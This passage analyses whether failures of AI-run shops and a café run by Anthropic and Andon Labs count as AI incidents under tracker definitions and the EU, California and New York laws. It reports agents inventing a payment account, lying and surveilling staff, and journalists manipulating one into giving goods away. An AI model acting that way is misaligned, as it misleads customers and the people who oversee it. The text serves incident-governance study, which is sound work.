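For each case, editors ask whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, and whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They also ask whether there was harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts.

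Near harm also requires that something outside the system prevented the damage. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because then a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

This condition matters for purchase approval because Atherton and McGregor say an AI system can include its human operators and the procedures around it. A person whose job is to complete the agent's orders is therefore plausibly a built-in safeguard. If so, when one of Andon Labs' agents agreed to sell laptops for $5 each, that would not count as near harm in the database, though it would still be a hazard under the OECD's definition. A company with good safeguards may thus have few entries in the database, even if its agent makes the same mistakes as other companies' agents.

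The database also comes closer to exempting tests, because its editors normally exclude benchmark failures, errors and hallucinations that stay inside testing and have no consequential use. The price cartels in Vending-Bench Arena fall under this rule, since no real customer paid the higher prices. But the editors can still include a test that does real damage.

### What the trackers recorded

The OECD's monitor takes its cases from the news and uses language models to label them. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service groups reports of the same event from more than 150,000 articles a day. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. The OECD does not verify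 the articles, and each entry carries a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. A listing in the monitor therefore does not mean that the OECD has ruled Project Vend an AI incident.

The OECD's entry on the first office shop is titled *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*. It mentions the non-existent payment account and lists consumers among those affected, but the model's stated reason for the label is that the shop's own loss was economic harm, which counts as harm to property. The amount of the loss matches the figures TIME published.

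OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* combines December 2025 news about the trials at Anthropic's offices and The Wall Street Journal into a single incident with losses of over $1,000. That figure presumably comes from the Journal's newsroom. A reader of the entry would not guess that Anthropic's own shops were making steady profits by then.

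The monitor's April 2026 entry on Andon Market, OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions*, shows how loosely the models applied the definition. It cites Luna's false statements, surveillance of employees and attempt to hire a painter in Afghanistan. It calls the attempted hire a malfunction with "potential harm", then in the next sentence calls the harms "realized and documented, not merely potential".

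Two of the three articles behind that entry have the same headline and date, so they are probably the same story on two websites. For one article, the model's reasons included labour rights, privacy and the painter's feelings, while for the other they included possible breaches of the law and harm to the shop's management. If both articles had the same text, the reasons depended partly on chance, and the vote among articles counted one story twice.

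In August the monitor also labelled the dismissal at Andon Market an incident. OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* bases the label on the shop's financial losses rather than the lost job, and acknowledges that people were involved in the final decision. Financial losses are a weak reason, since many new shops with human managers lose money too, and the same reasoning would make almost any unprofitable business with an AI manager an AI incident.

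The AI Incident Database is more selective, and its *Incident 1313* covers only the trial at The Wall Street Journal. It lists Anthropic as the developer, and the newspaper and Andon Labs as both the deployers and the harmed parties. The entry has one source, Stern's article, and takes its date of 18 December 2025 from that article because the exact day the losses began is unknown.

A program added further tags from a classification of AI risks developed at MIT. The tags list the cause as a lack of capability or robustness, the timing as "post-deployment" and the intent as "unintentional". The "unintentional" tag is right about Claudius, which was supposed to make a profit, but it leaves out the journalists, who were trying to make it fail.

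By August 2026, the database's page on Andon Labs listed no other incidents, so it did not include the first office shop or the April events at Andon Market. The first shop may never get its own entry, because the database groups an event under an existing incident as a "variant" if the system, causes and harms are much the same. Both trials involved a Claude-based shopkeeper that gave goods away because customers asked.

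### What the laws require

The trackers can list whatever meets their definitions, but a law has to specify who must report and by when.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable event | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident |
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
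| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Position in December 2026 | Rules for high-risk systems in employment start on 2 December 2027 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU AI Act's definition resembles the OECD's but has a much higher threshold. As Perset and Aranda quote it, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition also includes any infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, without the word "serious". An AI manager that lost its owner $1,000 would therefore not have caused a serious incident, but it might have if it had underpaid one woman because of her sex.

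The duty to report covers only high-risk systems, which include AI for hiring and managing workers. A vending machine is unlikely to qualify, but the café in Stockholm probably would, because Mona screened and interviewed applicants. However, the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for such systems now start in December 2027, more than a year later than first planned. Serious incidents will then generally have to be reported within 15 days, deaths within ten and the most urgent cases within two, according to the certification company AI CERTs.

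Calling the café an experiment would not have helped Andon Labs much under these rules. The Act exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment the European Union adopted in 2026, lets companies run such tests of high-risk systems before launch if they follow a testing plan. They must still report any serious incident during the test.

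California took a different approach and regulated the developers of the most powerful models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its developer must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury;
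- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, causing death or injury;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

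SB 53 makes a narrow exception for tests. Deception, the fourth kind of incident, counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The exception covers a laboratory test that tempts a model to deceive its developer, but probably not a shop whose designers hoped for a profit. The other kinds of incident have no such exception, so a death caused by loss of control would be reportable even if it happened during an evaluation.

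New York's definition is the same, including the exception. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, shortens the usual deadline to 72 hours and sends the reports to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It excludes academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York, but that exclusion would not cover Anthropic or Andon Labs. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

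Neither state requires anything of the business that uses the model. If Claudius had done something reportable, Anthropic would have had to report it, rather than Andon Labs, which ran the shops. In the EU, the provider of the whole system would have to report it. For the café, that would probably be Andon Labs, since it built Mona on Google's model.

### Five failures under the definitions

The trackers have not judged most of the failures individually. The table applies the trackers' definitions and the three laws to five of the failures, treating all three laws as already in effect.

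| Event | OECD definitions | AI Incident Database rules | Why no law would require a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented Venmo account | Incident if a customer lost money, otherwise a hazard | Incident if a customer lost money, otherwise probably a product error | No injury, and any loss was tiny |
| Identity episode | Hazard at most | Probably not an incident | No known injury, and no attempt to get around Anthropic's controls |
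| Onion contract | Hazard, as a near miss | Possibly an incident, as near harm | No loss or injury |
| Newsroom giveaways | Incident | Incident 1313 | No injury, and losses of about $1,000 |
| Dismissal at Andon Market | Doubtful | Doubtful | No known injury or breach of the employee's rights |

The Venmo account is hard to classify because Anthropic never disclosed whether a customer lost money. If one did, this is a clearer incident than the shop's own loss, since the victim was a buyer who had followed the shopkeeper's instructions. The monitor's label for the shop is right, but it is based on the shop's loss, which is the less important harm.

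The identity episode attracted the most attention of the five and has the weakest claim to be an incident. It made at least one person very uncomfortable, and psychological harm counts, but Atherton and McGregor exclude mere annoyance and false answers that nobody relies on. The case would be stronger if a customer had waited for the promised in-person delivery and lost something as a result.

The onion contract comes closest to the database's idea of near harm. Seymour Cash had agreed to a bet that could have cost the shop money, and it withdrew only because an employee outside the system intervened. The likely loss may have been too small to qualify, however. The Onion Futures Act does not affect the OECD's classification, which counts breaches of law only when the law protects fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Claudius's offer of a security job below the minimum wage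 is a better example of a hazard under that rule.

The dismissal is hard to classify because it is unclear whether the AI caused the harm. Atherton and McGregor treat a consequential decision about an identifiable worker as a possible incident, and losing a job is consequential. But the harm must be one that probably would not have happened in the same way without the AI. The employee was persistently late, and a human boss might well have acted sooner. Under the OECD's definition, the lost wages could count as financial harm, but then so would the lost wages of anyone a company dismissed for good reason with an AI system's help.

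### The cost of a low threshold, and of a high one

Under the OECD's low threshold, an unprofitable shop and an accident that injures someone both count as incidents, so the number of incidents alone doesn't distinguish them. A severity score would help. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* grades incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and the first shop's $200 loss would presumably get a 1.

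The count also depends heavily on publicity. Andon Labs' businesses account for at least four entries in the OECD's monitor, largely because the company and its partners told journalists about their failures. A firm whose AI agent overcharged thousands of customers would have no entries until somebody reported it. If executives saw these lists as a ranking of dangerous companies, they would have a reason not to disclose their failures.

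Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. The OECD's monitor returned 600 incidents affecting American workers between January 2023 and August 2024. Ledford identified only 57 labour-related incidents in the AI Incident Database, even without a date limit. Part of the gap arises because software tagged the OECD's cases, while Ledford checked the others by hand. Ledford also warned that trackers built on news reports over-represent some industries and reproduce the journalists' framing. The entries on Andon Market show both problems.

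Still, small failures are worth recording. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes near misses in its definition of an incident, and lists uses for the reports such as preventing repeats, spotting new risks and pricing insurance. The $5 laptops cost nobody anything, but a bank planning to let an agent approve refunds would want to know about them.

A high reporting threshold excludes this kind of warning, and California's rose as the bill progressed. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists changes that narrowed some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments added a requirement of death or bodily injury to the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. A developer that lost control of a model for a day but regained it before anyone was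 hurt might therefore have nothing to report, unless the model had also deceived it. Regulators could learn the most from such an incident with the least harm done.

Lawmakers had a reason to narrow the reporting requirement, since reports of every malfunction, including invented meetings and missing candy, would overwhelm a small state office. But failures that developers aren't legally required to report could still be recorded. SB 53 already encourages, but doesn't require, developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models. A similar voluntary channel for near misses, with a severity grade on each report, could have included the laptop case without treating it as a disaster. The public knows about that case only because Andon Labs chose to publish it.

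## Experimental finding or operational incident: the arguments

People who agree on everything that happened in one of these shops can still disagree about whether a failure was an experimental finding or an operational incident. An experimental finding is the result of a test, which the organisers then report as knowledge, while an operational incident is an event in a working business that harmed somebody. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that the definition of an incident affects what people monitor, report and investigate. As more governments regulate AI, the definition also determines which companies carry obligations and liability.

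### The case for "finding"

The organisers wanted to see the agents fail. Andon Labs wrote in August 2025 that it deploys autonomous organisations to "expose safety problems before they can cause widespread harm". It accepted less realistic customers because they attacked its machines daily, which it described as a way to crowdsource safety testing. Anthropic said that simulations have limits, and that the shop had exposed it to "the sheer variety of unexpected situations" that arise when a model has autonomy. When the newsroom's shop gave everything away, Anthropic said this had been the point, according to Stern's article as republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

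Car makers do something similar when they drive a new car into a wall to test it. Nobody records the crash as a road accident, because the company meant to wreck its own car and kept bystanders away. The first office shop met most of the same conditions. Its customers worked for Anthropic, which made the model, and knew they were dealing with an AI. The loss of about $200 came out of money the organisers had set aside. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so its starting balance and the people who made its purchases roughly limited the damage, though the newsroom's shop apparently lost more than the $1,000 it started with.

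Anthropic also planned to publish the results. It wrote in its first report that research like Project Vend "helps us to anticipate and reason about" AI systems that earn money without human help. It called the office a "controlled, experimental environment" and said that wider future use of AI-run businesses "would create higher stakes for similar mishaps". In December 2025 it added that employees had been finding "the flaws that might lead to genuine problems in real-life deployments", so it evidently did not regard its own shop as one of those deployments.

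Supporters of the word "finding" also worry that calling such failures "incidents" would discourage openness. In December 2025, 36 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society met privately in London to discuss AI incidents. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by The Future Society, the non-profit that convened them, says that a company that discloses an incident faces a damaged reputation, legal liability and attention from regulators. It warns that punitive rules discourage disclosure altogether. Andon Labs could have avoided all these risks by keeping its agents in simulation, or by running the same shops and publishing nothing.

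The worry is reasonable, but it is more about penalties than about the label itself. Trackers have listed several of Andon Labs' trials as incidents, and the company has kept opening businesses and describing their failures. But trackers can't fine anyone, so this doesn't show how a company would react to a label with legal consequences. According to the same summary, companies under-report serious harm when reporting is purely voluntary. A rule that exempted every experiment would in effect make reporting voluntary for any company that called its business an experiment.

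### The case for "incident"

The comparison with a crash test does not fit the invented payment account. Engineers choose the wall, the speed and the dummies, but nobody at Anthropic or Andon Labs chose to have Claudius direct customers' money to an account that did not exist. No customer could have agreed beforehand to a failure that nobody expected. The organisers had prepared for failure in general, but not for this one, which would have surprised any shop owner.

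The money and the goods were real too. An employee who sent $20 to the wrong account and never got it back would have lost $20, even if Anthropic learned a lot from the mistake.

The argument is stronger for the businesses that Andon Labs opened to the public. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objected that such experiments "steal time from people". When Mona made a mistake with one of the café's orders, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. In another experiment, AI Village, agents had infuriated the programmer Rob Pike with an unsolicited thank-you email. Willison thought that wasting the time of suppliers and police was much worse. He wanted a person to check any outgoing action that affects outsiders.

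Some of the burden fell on the staff. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Swedish workplaces. Emrah Karakaya, an economist at Stockholm's KTH Royal Institute of Technology, asked Brooks who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning. Nobody has reported such a case, but a sick customer would need a doctor and perhaps compensation even though the café is an experiment.

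A company could also use the word "experiment" to avoid scrutiny. Andon Labs presented its San Francisco shop as a controlled experiment in autonomous retail, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026), and Brooks found the café billed the same way. Neither had a comparison business, and in May 2026 it was unclear how long the café's experiment would last. Andon Labs and its agents described the businesses differently to other audiences. The company tells job applicants on Y Combinator's site that it launches and scales autonomous organisations, and that its first, the machine at Anthropic's office, "was a huge hit". Luna's blog post *On Running a Real Business* contains the sentence "If this store fails, it's my failure".

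If a company calls the same shop a business when it does well and an experiment when it does badly, it can never be said to have failed. This is a reason to be cautious about the word "experiment", but it doesn't show that Andon Labs has misused it. The company accepted the legal duties of an employer and published its own account of the dismissal. The word "controlled" deserves more suspicion. Anthropic used it to describe its own office in June 2025, but by December it described the newsroom as "an adversarial environment we didn't control".

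In 2026, Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. Few people would call these events only a finding, and Anthropic called them incidents in the title of its account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

### Using both words

Medicine has long treated the same event as both an incident and a finding. When a patient in a drug trial has a serious reaction, doctors promptly report it as an adverse event to protect patients, and researchers later include it in the results to show what the drug does. By the same reasoning, Claudius's invented account can be called an incident because of what happened to the customers and a finding because of what people learned from it.

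Andon Labs evidently saw no conflict between calling an event an incident and calling it a finding. In the introduction to its August 2025 safety report, it promises "safety incidents and model misbehavior traces", which it then presents in a chapter called "Findings". There it calls the case of the $5 laptops "this incident", although the OECD would class it as a hazard. So the company was using the word loosely, as most people do, and probably had no formal definition in mind.

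*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and similar systems, records this distinction in two fields. One shows how an event came to light: as an attack in the wild, a failure with no attacker, a weakness reported to the vendor, or a researcher's demonstration. The other shows whether a real party suffered a real consequence. Kumar and colleagues state that a controlled test on a live system can still harm a third party.

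Such overlaps are uncommon in their catalogue. Only 5 of the 285 demonstrations and reported weaknesses involved real harm, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that had no attacker. The catalogue contains only what somebody disclosed and the researchers found, so these figures are not failure rates. But the overlaps show that a single entry can record both a test and the damage it caused.

Andon Labs could accept that the invented account was both a finding and an incident and still not know whether to report it to an authority, how quickly, or what should happen next. Findings and incidents differ most clearly in how soon people need to hear about them. Anthropic could reasonably take about two months after the first trial to write up what it had learned, but a customer who had just paid the wrong account needed to know the same day.

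It is also unclear who should report an incident. The Future Society notes in its summary that developers understand how a model behaves, while the companies that deploy it see the effects, and that contracts often keep each from seeing the other's data. Anthropic and Andon Labs worked closely enough on the first shop to avoid much of this problem. In Stockholm, the model came from Google and Andon Labs ran the café, so a full account of a serious failure might need information from both companies.

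The summary lists as unresolved whether disclosure should automatically lead to regulatory action or only add to the evidence. A company could accept calling its failures incidents if disclosure only added to the evidence, but resist the word if it led to regulatory action. Using both "finding" and "incident" therefore settles the dispute over terms but shifts the disagreement to who must report what, and with what consequences.

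### Where the sides part

Five facts about a trial do most of the work in this disagreement, and they point in different directions for the three best-known trials.

| | First office shop | The Wall Street Journal | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bore the loss | The organisers, and possibly customers who paid the invented account | Organisations that had agreed to the trial | Andon Labs, but outsiders lost time |
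| Who had agreed to take part | Anthropic's employees, in general terms | The journalists | Staff, but not every applicant, customer or supplier |
| Whether anyone provoked the failure | Often, but not the invented account | Mostly | Rarely |
| Whether the operator could stop and reverse it | Mostly | Mostly | Only in part |
| Whether the business would have run anyway | No | No | Unclear |

The size of the loss matters less than who suffered it. The newsroom's shop lost several times as much as the first office shop, but the organisations that bore the losses had chosen to take the risk. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, distinguishes security from safety. Conventional security reports assume that an attacker exploits a weakness and harms the system's operator, whereas safety means protecting outsiders from the AI system. The newsroom giveaways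 fit the security pattern, with the journalists as attackers and the shop as the victim. The invented account is a safety problem because Claudius put its customers' money at risk without any attacker.

A useful report on the newsroom would therefore explain how the forged board minutes worked, and one on the account would start by finding the people who had paid. The company bore the financial losses at Andon Market, but two visitors spent about two weeks trying to buy a pair of mugs.

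Participants consented less fully with each successive trial, except that the journalists probably best understood what they were joining. Stern had accepted an invitation to test the machine, and her colleagues set out to break it. Anthropic's employees had agreed to buy snacks from an AI, but not to be given false payment details. In San Francisco, some people applied for a job without knowing that an AI would interview them.

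People who did know may not have felt wronged. One part-time employee, who had been at Andon Market from the start, said in Pirate Wires' *The first human fired by AI* (2026) that the work was "the easiest job I've ever had" and that his manager was "a damn near non-entity". His colleague's dismissal had not unsettled him, and he worried more that Luna was failing to make money. His account usefully tempers the more dramatic headlines, but it comes from an employee who kept his job.

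Provocation does not neatly separate findings from incidents, because unprovoked failures are often the more valuable findings. If a journalist spends hours persuading a machine that it is Soviet, the giveaway that follows looks like a test result. Kumar and colleagues compared their catalogue with InjecAgent, a test of AI agents, and found that an attacker triggers every one of InjecAgent's 1,054 cases. Such a test could not have revealed the account that Claudius invented while trying to collect payment. Because nobody provoked that failure, it looks more like an incident, but it is also more informative.

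The dismissal at Andon Market was also provoked, but by the operator. Andon Labs wrote that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to decide, and Luna thought a person should deliver the news in a conversation. Yet in its post of 14 August, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), the company called this "Luna's decision" and, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human. The nudge weakens the event as a finding, but the employee still lost the job.

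An operator that can stop failures makes a trial safer, but it is also more responsible for the failures it allows. Andon Labs bought the tungsten cubes for the first shop and could have refused to. It could also refund customers if it knew who had paid. In the newsroom trial, the PlayStation was returned but the snacks could not be, and Andon Labs eventually shut Claudius down.

At Andon Market, human review of the dismissal and significant purchases covered the decisions Andon Labs could anticipate. It did little for rejected applicants, because those who didn't know an AI had turned them down had no particular reason to ask a person to reconsider.

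The last row of the table covers whether anybody would have run the business without wanting to learn from it. The newsroom's shop closed after three weeks, and Anthropic had no plans to enter the vending trade. Andon Market is harder to classify. The Next Web called an AI store manager "a stress test, not a product", and Andon Labs said it had never expected a profit, which suggests that the shop existed for research or publicity. But the shop had a three-year lease, paid staff and customers off the street, and Andon Labs says that it launches autonomous businesses.

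A trial can also become less of an experiment over time. The machine at Anthropic's office was plainly an experiment in the spring of 2025. By June 2026, Lichtenberg reported, Petersson was presenting it to executives as a sign of what AI-run companies could do. If a business has no end date and its organisers no longer have a particular question to answer, it is harder to call it an experiment, even if it began as one.

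The newsroom trial is the clearest case of a finding among the three, despite its losses, because the participants had agreed to take part and provoked most of the failures, and the organisers ended the trial. The first office shop also produced mainly findings, but the invented account was an incident too if any customer lost money. Andon Market's mistakes affected people who had not agreed to take part, so they have the strongest claim to be incidents, though most were small.

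The most important of the five facts is whether somebody suffered a loss they had not agreed to bear. If so, that person is owed an explanation and perhaps money, whatever the organisers were trying to learn. Whether someone provoked the failure and what the business was for matter more for interpreting the failure than for deciding what anyone is owed. Whether the operator can reverse the failure mainly affects how urgently somebody needs to act.

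### A record for both purposes

Andon Labs and Anthropic could satisfy much of both sides by keeping one log during each trial and publishing it with the results.

| What the log records | Use as a finding | Use after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss, and who bore it | Shows what a type of mistake costs | Shows whom to repay |
| People affected, and whether they had agreed | Shows how far a failure spread | Shows whom to tell |
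| Each human intervention | Shows how much the agent did alone | Shows whether the operator acted in time |
| Near misses, and what stopped them | Reveals failures that the accounts would hide | Shows which safeguards others need |

The log would also need enough detail to explain causes, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide into three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*: system factors, such as training, instructions and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the information available; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They say investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about its tools to tell these causes apart.

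The cause of the invented account could fall into any of the three groups. The designers may never have given Claudius the correct account name (a system factor), a customer may have mentioned a wrong name in Slack (a contextual factor), or Claudius may have failed to look up the right name when it was available (a cognitive error). Each would call for a different remedy, but Anthropic's published description does not show which one occurred.

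Andon Labs published the model's reasoning behind the invented safety inspection, which showed how much a fuller record can add. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack such material because it can be sensitive. They recommend that developers and deployers keep it and give it to investigators on request.

That arrangement would suit a small shop. Andon Labs could publish totals and short descriptions while keeping customers' messages and the details of an employee's dismissal private. This would be extra work for a small company, but its staff already read most of the conversations and carried out many of the interventions themselves, so much of the work would be writing down what they had done.

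Publishing the log with the results would also ease the worry about discouraging open tests, since readers would see each failure alongside the conditions that produced it. Publication should not delay warning anyone who lost money. Andon Labs may still be able to reconstruct the most important missing entry for the first office shop. It recorded payments in its own database, so it could start looking for customers who paid the invented account by checking for special orders it delivered without receiving payment.
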